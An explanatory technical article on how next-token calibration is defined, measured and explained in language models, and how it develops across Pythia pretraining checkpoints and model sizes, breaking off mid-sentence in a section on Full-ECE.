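# How calibration and confidence-regulating neurons develop during language model pretraining and with model size

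## What calibration means for a language model and how it is measured

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often each prediction comes true. If a weather service forecasts an 80% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about eighty of them, its forecasts are calibrated at that level. Similarly, when a calibrated language model gives a piece of text an 80% chance of coming next, that text comes next about 80% of the time.

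Models trained only to predict text tend to be well calibrated, although nobody trains them for it directly. One explanation is that calibration follows from minimising the training loss, in which case it should hold at almost any stage of training. Another is that it depends on something that happens in a particular phase. Researchers have also found individual neurons that raise or lower a model's confidence, but it is unclear when these form or whether calibration needs them. Evidence on these questions needs careful interpretation because the usual measurements capture less than their names suggest.

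### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands. At each position in a text the network computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Multiplying every logit by a number above one increases the differences and moves probability towards the top token, without changing which token is on top.

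During training, the network receives real text, and its loss at each position is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.69 nats if the network gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 nats if it gave a probability of 0.01. Each training step adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on a large body of general text. A base model has only been pretrained, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at a given step.

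Confidence and entropy both describe how certain a prediction is. Confidence is the probability of the most likely token. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how widely the distribution spreads across all tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and 10.8 nats when 50,000 tokens share it equally. Entropy usually falls as confidence rises, but two predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. With confidence at 0.5, entropy is 0.69 nats if a single other token takes the remaining half, and about 4.1 nats if a thousand tokens split it evenly.

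### The Pythia models

Studying how calibration develops requires checkpoints from throughout training, but most developers release only the finished model. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released such checkpoints with *Pythia*. Their main suite has eight sizes, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). They trained one copy of the suite on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and a second copy on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. Each training step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run covers about 300 billion.

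Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training starts, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. The early checkpoints are useful because by step 1,000 a model has already processed about two billion tokens and may have changed considerably. All models in a copy of the suite are trained on the same text in the same order, so differences between models at the same step cannot come from their training data.

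A trend across the eight model sizes can reflect differences other than size. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is about eight times higher for the 70-million-parameter model than for the 12-billion-parameter one. Depth doesn't rise steadily with size either, since the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers and the 1-billion-parameter model has 16. Comparing checkpoints of a single model avoids this problem.

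### Two definitions of calibration

The definition in most common use concerns only the top prediction. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, stated it for classifiers, which are networks that choose among a fixed set of labels. A language model fits the description if each token counts as a label. The condition is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

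This is confidence calibration. Full calibration is stricter and requires that, among all positions where the model outputs the probability vector $s$, each token $i$ comes next a fraction $s_i$ of the time. Suppose a model repeatedly gives three tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they come next 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its full distribution isn't, because the probabilities of the second and third tokens are wrong. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, criticize later work for not always recognizing how much weaker confidence calibration is. The difference is large for a language model, because confidence calibration leaves tens of thousands of probabilities unchecked at every position. But checking full calibration directly is impractical, because the same vector almost never occurs twice.

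Under either definition, a model's calibration depends on the text used to measure it. For example, if a model has confidence 0.8 in every prediction and is right 90% of the time on code and 70% on prose, it is calibrated on an equal mixture of the two. But it is underconfident by ten percentage points on the code alone and overconfident by ten on the prose alone.

### Expected calibration error and its blind spots

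Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so a finite test set has too few predictions at any exact value, such as 0.83, to measure accuracy there. Researchers therefore group nearby values into bins. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts that Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. Rain followed eight of the fifteen forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%. A reliability diagram plots such a table, with confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis and perfect calibration on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

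Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, applied this to next-token prediction. They drew 100,000 samples from held-out parts of the Pile, picked a random position in each, and counted a prediction as correct if the model's token matched the one in the text. Then they sorted the predictions into ten bins of equal width and computed the expected calibration error, or ECE:

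$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence within the bin.

For example, a model might make 1,000 predictions, 600 with confidence 0.9 and 400 with confidence 0.5. If 510 of the first group and 220 of the second are correct, the accuracies are 0.85 and 0.55. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.05 in both groups, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.05$. The ECE does not show that the model is overconfident on the larger group and underconfident on the smaller. A reliability diagram would show both errors, but not how many predictions each point represents, and Zhu and colleagues warn that a diagram can mislead when some bins are nearly empty.

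ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If all 1,000 predictions go into one bin, the mean confidence is 0.74, the accuracy is 0.73 and the ECE is only 0.01, because the two errors now offset each other. Tiny changes in confidence can also matter. A model that has confidence 0.5 everywhere and is right half the time has an ECE of zero. If its confidence rises to 0.501 wherever it is right and falls to 0.499 wherever it is wrong, ten equal bins separate the two groups at the 0.5 edge, and the ECE jumps to almost 0.5. With fifteen bins, the number Guo and colleagues used, both groups share a bin and the ECE stays at zero.

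How much this matters in practice is less clear. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) compared binned ECE with a smoothed version on trained image classifiers and found that the two stayed close. These experiments were initial and covered only images, but they suggest that ECE is usable for broad comparisons if the bins stay fixed. A difference of 0.01 in ECE between two papers that use different bins probably means nothing.

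SmoothECE removes the bins. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, take each prediction's residual, $y - c$, where $c$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 if the prediction was correct and 0 if not. They average the residuals of neighbouring predictions with a bell-shaped weight $K_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$, and add up the absolute values along the confidence scale:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\,[K_\sigma(t, c)\,(y - c)]\,\bigr|\,dt$$

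A wider bell gives a smaller or equal result, and at exactly one width the result equals the width itself. This value is the SmoothECE, so the user has no setting to choose. In the example of 1,000 predictions, it is again 0.05.

Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that SmoothECE always lies between half the distance to calibration and twice the square root of that distance, where the distance is the smallest average change to the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated. These bounds rule out sudden jumps of the kind above, but they are loose, so a distance of 0.01 allows a SmoothECE anywhere from 0.005 to 0.2. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists an unrelated metric, also called "Smooth ECE", that smooths the outcomes instead of the residuals, with a fixed width of 0.01.

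### Calibration, accuracy and telling right from wrong

A model can have a low ECE and be nearly useless. For example, a model could ignore the context and always predict the unigram distribution, which gives each token its overall frequency in the training text. If the most common token makes up 4% of all text, the model predicts that token everywhere with confidence 0.04 and is right 4% of the time. This model is calibrated, even in the full sense. SmoothECE would not flag it either, and *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticises SmoothECE's diagrams for leaving out sharpness, which is roughly how much the predictions vary informatively from case to case.

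Accuracy, discrimination and calibration are separate properties. Accuracy is how often the top prediction is right. Discrimination is whether confidence is higher on right predictions than on wrong ones. Calibration is whether confidence matches accuracy at each confidence level. Two models that are both right 70% of the time can still differ in discrimination and calibration. If one has confidence 0.7 on every prediction, it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. If the other has confidence 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.95 whenever it is wrong, its discrimination is perfect, since a threshold at 0.97 separates the right predictions from the wrong ones, but its ten-bin ECE is about 0.28.

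Guo and colleagues improved a trained network's calibration without changing its accuracy by dividing all its logits by one number, the temperature, which they fitted on held-out data. A temperature above one flattens the probabilities without changing their ranking. On a 110-layer image classifier, this cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% and kept the predictions the same.

A fix of this kind can also serve as a measurement. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, show that the calibration part of a model's loss equals the amount by which the best possible remapping of its outputs would lower that loss:

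$$\text{calibration error} = \text{Risk}(f) - \min_g \text{Risk}(g \circ f)$$

Risk is the expected loss, $f$ is the model, and $g$ is any function that takes a vector of output probabilities and returns another. The loss that remains after applying the best $g$ is the refinement error, which reflects how well the model's outputs separate labels. In practice, researchers fit $g$ on some data and measure how much it reduces the loss on held-out data. This reduction is the recalibration gain, and a large gain indicates miscalibration. With cross-entropy as the loss, the gain depends on the whole distribution over tokens, whereas ECE uses only the top token. The context-free model also has no gain, but its refinement error is very large, which ECE alone would not show.

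If each of the 1,000 predictions in the example is a two-way choice between right and wrong, the average loss is 0.538 nats. Lowering the 0.9 confidences to 0.85 and raising the 0.5 confidences to 0.55 reduces it to 0.529, a gain of about 0.009 nats. The same five-point error adds more than twice as much loss per prediction at 0.9 as at 0.5, but ECE weights the two equally. Adjusting the temperature could achieve only part of the gain. A temperature of about 1.27 lowers 0.9 to 0.85, but no temperature changes 0.5 in a two-way choice, so that group would stay underconfident and the measured gain would be about 0.007 nats.

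The method's weakness is that it can search only a small family of maps. Berta and colleagues point out that a search over all possible maps would overfit any finite data set. A gain near zero therefore means that no map in the chosen family helps, but a map outside it still might.

### Tokens, answers and long texts

Calibration is easiest to test on the next token, and most of the measurements on pretraining do this. That may be enough for a multiple-choice question, where a single letter carries the whole answer, but it isn't enough for an open question, where the same answer can be worded in several ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking for the capital of France, which a model may answer with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. If the model splits its probability among these three openings, its confidence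 in the first token may be under one half even though almost every answer it could produce means the same thing.

For such cases, Nakkiran and colleagues sample many answers to each question, group them by meaning using another language model, and take the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. Calibration of these shares is called semantic calibration. Next-token calibration does not by definition guarantee semantic calibration, because the probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of many different strings, each of which is a product of many next-token probabilities.

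Calibration can also be measured on a third object, long generated text. Each token a model generates becomes part of the context for the next, so after a few hundred tokens the model is continuing its own text, which may be unlike anything in its training data. The usual next-token test doesn't cover this case because its context always comes from the data set. Entropy calibration does, by comparing the model's entropy on text it generates with its loss on text people wrote. A model could have a next-token ECE close to zero on the Pile and still drift towards too much or too little entropy over a page of its own text. A result about one of the three objects is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

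## Why next-token training favours calibrated probabilities

Miscalibration raises a model's cross-entropy loss, so training that lowers the loss tends to remove miscalibration. How well this argument holds depends on which changes training can make to the model and on whether the training loss matches the loss on new text.

### Three parts of the loss

Take all the positions where a model outputs the same probability vector $q$, and let $c(q)$ be the actual frequencies of the tokens that come next there. The average loss within this group is

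$$-\sum_i c_i \ln q_i = H(c) + \text{KL}(c\,\|\,q), \qquad \text{KL}(c\,\|\,q) = \sum_i c_i \ln\frac{c_i}{q_i}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if $q$ equals $c$ and positive otherwise, so any mismatch between probabilities and frequencies adds to the loss.

The first term, $H(c)$, is the uncertainty about the next token for someone who sees only the model's output. Some of it would remain even for someone who made perfect use of the context, and the rest is information that the model failed to use. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, separate the two. With $X$ for the context and $Y$ for the next token, the average loss over all positions is

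$$L = \underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{I(Y; X \mid q)}_{\text{missed information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(c(q)\,\|\,q)}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

The first two parts together are the refinement error described earlier. The best possible remapping removes the third part by replacing each $q$ with $c(q)$. No remapping can recover the missed information, because a remapping takes only the model's output as input, not the context.

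For example, suppose a text has two equally common contexts and two possible tokens. Token "a" comes next 80% of the time in the first context and 20% in the second. The table gives the loss of four models in nats.

| Probability of "a" in the two contexts | Irreducible | Missed information | Calibration error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.693 |
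| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.140 | 0.640 |
| 0.65 and 0.65 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.047 | 0.740 |

The model in the third row distinguishes the two contexts perfectly, and its only fault is overconfidence. Its loss is $-0.8 \ln 0.95 - 0.2 \ln 0.05 = 0.640$, which exceeds the loss of the true probabilities by 0.140, and all of this excess is calibration error. Dividing its logits by about 2.12 turns 0.95 and 0.05 into 0.8 and 0.2 and removes the excess. The fourth model doesn't use the context and also gives "a" too high a probability. No finite temperature brings 0.65 down to 0.5, but subtracting 0.62 from the logit of "a" does. This correction produces the second model, which is calibrated but still uses none of the information in the context.

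The third model has a lower loss than the second, even though the second is calibrated and the third isn't. A model could therefore move from the second row to the third during training, and its calibration would get worse as its loss fell. So a falling loss isn't enough to show that calibration is improving. The third model's loss would stay below the second's until its confidence reached about 0.964, where both losses would be 0.693.

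The second row is also a small version of the earlier model that always outputs the unigram distribution. Its loss equals the entropy of that distribution, and it uses none of the information that contexts give about the next token. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that any fully calibrated model has an average loss equal to the average entropy of its predictions. The model in the third row is far from meeting this condition, with an average entropy of 0.199 nats and a loss of 0.640 nats.

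### When no easy improvement is left

Cross-entropy is a proper loss, which means that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. A model that reached this minimum would be calibrated, because the true probabilities are. No language model reaches it, because a network can represent only some functions and training finds only an approximate minimum among those.

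Within a limited family of models, minimising a proper loss can make calibration worse. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example with logistic regression, a simple classifier whose logit is a linear function of its input. Two classes are equally common, with inputs spread evenly from −3 to 1 for class 0 and from −1 to 3 for class 1. Where they overlap, from −1 to 1, the true probability of class 1 is 0.5. Logistic regression would be perfectly calibrated if it output 0.5 for every input, but the fit with the lowest loss rises from about 0.2 to about 0.8 across the overlap, so nearly all its predictions there differ from the true probability.

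Moving every output between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.5 would lower the loss, but logistic regression cannot do this because the result is no longer a straight line in the logit. Błasiok and colleagues build their theory on this observation. Its exact form is that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its outputs lowers its expected loss. If the outputs already match the observed frequencies, changing them cannot lower a proper loss. If they don't match, replacing each output with the observed frequency lowers the loss.

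This exact form is too strict for neural networks, which are never perfectly calibrated and can't apply arbitrary functions to their outputs. The main theorem therefore allows only gentle adjustments and measures how much they help. It covers labels with two values, $y = 0$ or $1$, and its simplest version uses the squared loss. The post-processing gap of a predictor $f$ is

$$\text{gap}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,(y - f(x))^2 - \inf_{\kappa}\, \mathbb{E}\,(y - \kappa(f(x)))^2$$

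Here $\kappa$ ranges over adjustments whose shift, $\kappa(v) - v$, changes no faster than $v$ itself. To measure calibration, the theorem uses the smooth calibration error, or smCE, which is not the SmoothECE described earlier. It is the largest possible average of $(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))$, where $\eta$ is any function with values between −1 and 1 that also changes no faster than its input. The two quantities bound each other:

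$$\text{smCE}^2 \le \text{gap} \le 2\,\text{smCE}$$

The proof of the left side adds $\beta\,\eta(v)$ to every prediction $v$, where $\eta$ is a function for which the average is $\beta$. Expanding the square gives one term that lowers the loss by $2\beta^2$ and another that raises it by at most $\beta^2$, so the adjustment lowers the loss by at least $\beta^2$. A gentle adjustment can therefore always lower a miscalibrated predictor's loss.

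Cross-entropy needs a modified version because it penalises extreme mistakes without limit. Suppose two events have true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and a predictor gives them almost 0 and almost 1. Its smooth calibration error stays near 0.05, but its loss, and with it the possible saving, grows without bound. Błasiok and colleagues therefore apply the adjustments to the logit and limit each shift to 4. They also define a version of the calibration error on logits, written smCE\* here, which is never smaller than the ordinary one. The bounds become

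$$2\,\text{smCE}_*^2 \le \text{gap} \le 4\,\text{smCE}_*$$

In the earlier example, the model that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has a gap of 0.140 nats and an smCE\* of 0.11. For that smCE\*, the bounds allow any gap between 0.024 and 0.44 nats. The guarantee is also loose for small gaps. A gap of 0.0002 nats keeps the calibration error below 0.01, but a gap of 0.01 nats allows an error of up to 0.07. The theorem holds for any predictor, regardless of how accurate it is or how it was produced.

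### The step that remains an assumption

A small gap requires local loss optimality, meaning that no adjustment from a stated family would lower the model's expected loss. The theorem does not show that training achieves this. Błasiok and colleagues give three reasons to expect that it does, but give a proof for only one.

The proof concerns an idealised procedure that minimises the loss plus a complexity penalty with weight $\lambda$. If the family of models includes every adjusted version of its members, and an adjustment adds at most one unit of complexity, then the gap is at most $\lambda$. For the squared loss, smCE is then at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Some researchers believe that ordinary gradient training behaves like this procedure, but nobody has identified the penalty.

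The other two reasons are informal. The first is that if a few extra layers could make the adjustment and noticeably lower the test loss, the developers of a leading model would probably have added them. The second, which Błasiok and colleagues call speculative, is that the adjustment may be such a simple change to the weights that gradient training makes it anyway.

The assumption is easy to defend for some adjustments. A language model's final weight matrix, the unembedding matrix, turns its internal state into logits, so multiplying the matrix by a constant has the same effect as changing the temperature. The loss is a convex function of this constant, so once its derivative with respect to the constant is zero, no other temperature would give a lower loss on the training text. A similar argument applies to adding a fixed amount to one token's logit. The derivative of the loss with respect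 to that amount is the token's average predicted probability minus its actual frequency, so it is zero only when the two are equal.

Other adjustments are harder to make. A network that lowers confidence only where it is 0.9 and raises it only where it is 0.5 has to compute something close to its own confidence before it produces the final logits. A correction that depends on the entire probability vector would be harder still. The argument that next-token training favours calibration is therefore strongest for average frequencies and overall temperature, weaker for confidence calibration, and weakest for full calibration over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

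Nakkiran and colleagues extend the equivalence from binary labels to language models. They prove that confidence calibration over any chosen grouping of outputs is the same as local loss optimality for a matching family of adjustments. Treating each token as its own group gives next-token calibration, and grouping answers by meaning gives semantic calibration. The remaining step is again to assume that a base model is close to locally loss-optimal for every adjustment it could easily learn. This assumption is partly supported by a related theorem, which shows that if small models can represent a set of adjustments, those adjustments can't further lower the loss of the best model among somewhat larger ones. But the theorem assumes that training finds that best model, which gradient training doesn't guarantee.

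### The same argument for whole strings

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use similar reasoning to explain why base models produce falsehoods. They treat a model as a distribution $\hat{p}$ over whole strings, such as documents, and compare it with the distribution $p$ of the training text. Let $A$ be the set of strings whose probability under the model is above a fixed threshold. Their measure of miscalibration is

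$$\delta = \bigl|\hat{p}(A) - p(A)\bigr|$$

Suppose we multiply the model's probabilities for all strings in $A$ by a factor $s$, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one. The derivative of the loss with respect to $s$, at $s = 1$, is $\hat{p}(A) - p(A)$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, some value of $s$ other than 1 lowers the loss. For example, if a model gives the strings in $A$ a total probability of 0.3 but 40% of real text falls in $A$, then $\delta$ is 0.1, and multiplying by about 1.56 would lower the loss by 0.023 nats per string.

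A short calculation shows, without any assumptions, that $\delta$ equals this derivative. Training is expected to make $\delta$ small if the model is flexible enough to approximate the rescaling, so this argument depends on the same unproved step. It also establishes less because, as Kalai and colleagues note, $\delta$ checks a single threshold and is weaker than ECE. They add that a model giving every string the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero.

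### Overconfident image classifiers

All these arguments concern the expected loss on new data, whereas training lowers the loss on the training data. A network that sees each example many times can memorise the labels, and its training loss then falls below its loss on new data. Once the network ranks the correct label first on every training example, multiplying all its logits by any number above one lowers the training loss further, so training keeps pushing its confidence towards 1. If the same network is right on 80% of new examples in a two-way choice, raising its confidence from 0.8 to 0.99 increases its expected loss on them from 0.500 to 0.929 nats.

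Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why results on image classifiers conflict. The networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were overconfident. A single temperature removed most of the calibration error in one of them, which means that network was far from locally loss-optimal on new images. According to Błasiok and colleagues, developers trained classifiers of that generation on small datasets until the classifiers fitted every label, so the temperature that suited new images would have raised the training loss. They cite *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), by Minderer and colleagues, as evidence that later classifiers are well calibrated. Developers trained these later classifiers on very large datasets, where lowering the training loss is nearly the same as lowering the test loss.

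This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it because the two generations also differ in architecture and training method. Błasiok and colleagues say that calibration depends on both, and they claim only that their theory is consistent with the change. A cleaner test would be to train one architecture on datasets of different sizes and measure the recalibration gain on new images each time.

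A model can become overconfident while its test loss is still falling, as long as it gains information faster than its calibration error grows. In the two-context example, this would happen to a model that went from predicting 0.5 everywhere to predicting 0.95 and 0.05. Stopping training at the lowest test loss therefore doesn't rule out overconfidence, though training past that point makes it likely.

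### Repeated and unfamiliar text

Pretraining in a single pass largely avoids the problem of memorised labels. The model has not yet trained on the next batch of text, so its loss on that batch is a fair estimate of its loss on new text from the same source. Błasiok and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that training minimises the expected loss directly, and they mention one-pass training of language models as a case where this is reasonable. With repeated passes, the training loss is no longer a fair estimate of the loss on new text, and by this argument a model should grow increasingly overconfident once it has memorised enough of its data.

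Few studies appear to have measured calibration directly over repeated passes through pretraining data. The closest result comes from recursive self-training, in which a model trains on its own answers over several rounds. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) concludes that the easiest way to protect against overconfidence in this setting is to train on each generated answer only once and to sample the answers without cutting off unlikely tokens. This fits the prediction but is weak evidence about pretraining, because the model's own answers differ from human text and can cause overconfidence in other ways.

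The training loss does not measure performance on text unlike the training data, so calibration may not extend to such text. Local loss optimality on a mixture of texts guarantees calibration only on that mixture as a whole. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore need the stronger assumption that local loss optimality also holds on each test set separately. They consider this plausible if the test set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining text.

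The size of that part determines how much a correction can lower the average training loss. In the earlier example, the model is underconfident on code, with a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 90%. If the model can distinguish code from other text, raising its confidence on code to 0.9 lowers the loss by about 0.037 nats per prediction in a two-way choice. If code makes up half the training text, the average loss falls by 0.018 nats. If it makes up one token in 100,000, the average loss falls by less than a millionth of a nat, so training puts almost no pressure on the model to make the correction. For text that never occurs in training, the reduction is zero, and any calibration has to carry over from similar text.

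Measurements broadly agree with this. According to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), Liang and colleagues (2023) tested language models on a wide range of prompted classification tasks and found them almost always miscalibrated and overconfident. Prompted tasks differ from ordinary text in several ways, so this result can't show that unfamiliarity caused the miscalibration. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested 45 public checkpoints on ordinary web text from August 2026, chosen to limit overlap with the training data, and found that recalibration reduced the loss by less than 0.34%. Models seem to be much better calibrated on new text of a familiar kind than on unfamiliar tasks.

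### Changing the training objective

If calibration comes from the next-token loss, replacing that loss should damage it. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested this in *Know When You're Wrong* using Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward. The model's average expected calibration error (ECE) over seven tasks was 0.163. They trained it further on data covering the same tasks, using a different method in each run. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses the next-token loss, lowered the ECE to 0.034. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and DPO, which trains on preferences between pairs of answers, both made the model's confidence less reliable.

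All three runs used the same training data, so exposure to the tasks can't explain why only one helped. This supports the claim that the objective matters, at least for this model. But it doesn't show that pretraining reaches calibration in the same way, because fine-tuning started from a capable network and used examples of the tested tasks.

### What the argument predicts for pretraining

If the argument is right, calibration can appear early. Matching overall token frequencies or correcting the temperature takes only a small change to the weights, whereas learning grammar and facts takes far more text. A model could therefore remove most of its calibration error while still using little of the information in its context, the extreme case being the frequency-only predictor, which uses none.

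The first training steps are an exception, because an untrained network is badly calibrated even though its ECE is low. It spreads its probability almost evenly, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens its loss is about 10.8 nats. Its ECE is at most a few percentage points, because its confidence is close to zero and its top token is rarely right. But its full distribution is badly calibrated, since some tokens are thousands of times more common than others. Shifting each token's logit by a fixed amount would lower the loss from 10.8 nats to the entropy of the unigram distribution.

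Calibration should also be possible at any model size, as long as the network can represent the necessary adjustments. Larger models miss less information, but the theorem doesn't require the missed information to be small. In the small character-level models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained, recalibration removed less than 1% of the estimated reducible loss. The argument still allows calibration error to vary with size, because a larger network may be able to learn finer corrections.

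A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to state false birthdays at least 20% of the time. Their lower bound on errors weakens as the miscalibration $\delta$ grows, so a model that answered without such errors would have to be miscalibrated.

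The prediction would fail if a model's recalibration gain, measured on text like its training data, stayed large through a long stretch of single-pass pretraining. A brief rise in the gain would be weaker evidence against the prediction, because a model may learn a new pattern before it learns how confident to be about it. To show that calibration depends on a particular phase of training, researchers would need to find that simple corrections could improve calibration before that phase, but that training doesn't make them until the phase begins.

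## How next-token calibration changes during pretraining

If calibration follows from minimising the training loss, a model should become calibrated early in pretraining, long before it becomes accurate. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues ran an early test of this on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used checkpoints from steps 256 and 512, from step 2,000 and each doubling up to 128,000, and from step 143,000, the end of training. These checkpoints span about half a billion to 300 billion training tokens. The researchers also tested the final checkpoints of all eight Pythia sizes.

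At each checkpoint they measured accuracy and ten-bin ECE on three tasks. The first was the next-token test on the Pile described earlier. The second used T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia text in which the names of people, places and other entities are labeled. It tested only the first token of each entity, again with 100,000 samples. The third was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with five solved examples before each question. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

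### Ordinary text

On the Pile, accuracy and calibration both improved very early in training. Accuracy then kept rising, while the ECE stayed low for the rest of the run. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a model can be well calibrated while it still fits its data poorly. This finding agrees with the loss argument and is hard to reconcile with any theory that next-token calibration depends on a late phase of training.

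The timing of the early improvement is approximate because the series has no checkpoints before step 256 or between steps 512 and 2,000. The ECE is close to zero at the start of training, so it may have risen before it fell, if confidence at first grew faster than accuracy. Measuring the ECE at the Pythia checkpoints from steps 1 to 128 could show whether this happened.

Small changes in the ECE after the early drop mean little, because even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.003 by chance with 100,000 samples spread evenly over ten bins. A larger concern is that the whole time course comes from one training run of one model. Repeating the run with different random seeds, as in *PolyPythias*, would show how much the timing varies, but Zhu and colleagues used only one run to save computation.

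*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) provides some support from a very different setting. It reports that ECE also fell as models trained on artificial text generated from formal grammars. Adding information about each document's source to the training text made no significant difference to calibration.

At the end of training, ECE on the Pile was below 0.1 at every model size and differed only slightly between the smallest and largest models. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training text is so large and varied that a model can hardly become overconfident on common text. But 0.1 is a loose limit, since a model that was nine percentage points overconfident in every prediction would still fall below it.

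### Names and facts

On T-REx, later training mattered more. Before step 1,000, the model was almost never right at any level of confidence, so its ECE roughly equaled its average confidence. Both accuracy and calibration improved later in training, and both were better in larger models.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor early results to weights that were close to their random starting values. This seems doubtful for step 512, when the model had processed about a billion tokens. By then, it could have learned which words are common without having learned many names. If so, it would put some confidence in a common word where a name comes next and be wrong nearly every time.

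The task's design may also make calibration look worse than it is. Suppose a model is given "She moved to" and assigns "the" a probability of 0.4 and each possible city a lower one. If "the" comes next 40% of the time in such contexts, the prediction is calibrated. But the T-REx test keeps only positions where an entity begins. If the names in these contexts never start with "the", the model's top prediction is always wrong in the test, and its calibrated confidence of 0.4 counts as an error of 40 percentage points.

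This problem arises because the test selects positions by what came next, which isn't available to the model when it makes its prediction. A model that gets better at predicting when a name is coming would have a lower ECE on this test, even if it was calibrated on all text from the beginning. The improvement on T-REx is therefore good evidence that the model learned about entities, but weaker evidence that its calibration improved. Testing all positions with similar contexts, including those where no entity followed, would distinguish better calibration from better entity prediction.

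### Exam questions near chance

On MMLU, accuracy barely rose above chance during training, yet the ECE kept falling until the last checkpoint. Accuracy was near 25% in models of every size, but each larger model had a lower ECE. Zhu and colleagues found that the larger models' confidence covered a narrower and lower range. They suggest that these models may be more aware of what they can't answer.

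An overall drop in confidence is a simpler explanation, and it is enough to account for the numbers. If a model is right on 25% of questions and its confidence falls from 0.45 to 0.30 on every question, its ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.05. Its calibration has improved, but its confidence is still the same whether its answer is right or wrong, and a single change of temperature could have produced the same result. To support the claim about awareness, larger models would need to have higher confidence on the questions they got right than on those they got wrong.

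At step 143,000 the ECE on MMLU rose. Zhu and colleagues suggest that overfitting may be the cause. This is not very convincing, because overfitting to the training text should also have raised the ECE on held-out Pile text, and they report no such rise. The full run is also only about one pass through the Pile, which leaves little opportunity for memorisation. When accuracy is near chance, a small increase in average confidence is enough to raise the ECE, and one checkpoint can't show whether such an increase would have lasted.

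Zhu and colleagues' results on ordinary text suggest that calibration improves quickly and then changes little. They summarise their results as showing that longer training improves calibration, but that summary depends mostly on T-REx and MMLU, where ECE is hardest to interpret.

### Beyond the most likely token

These results concern only the top token. Checking each token in the vocabulary separately would cover the rest, but most tokens are too rare to check this way. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Full-ECE* that 30% of the vocabulary's tokens never appeared in a test set of 5,000 sentences, and another 41% appeared ten times or fewer.

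Their solution is to put the probabilities of all tokens into the same bins. At every position, each token in the vocabulary counts as a separate prediction. The measure they compute can be written as

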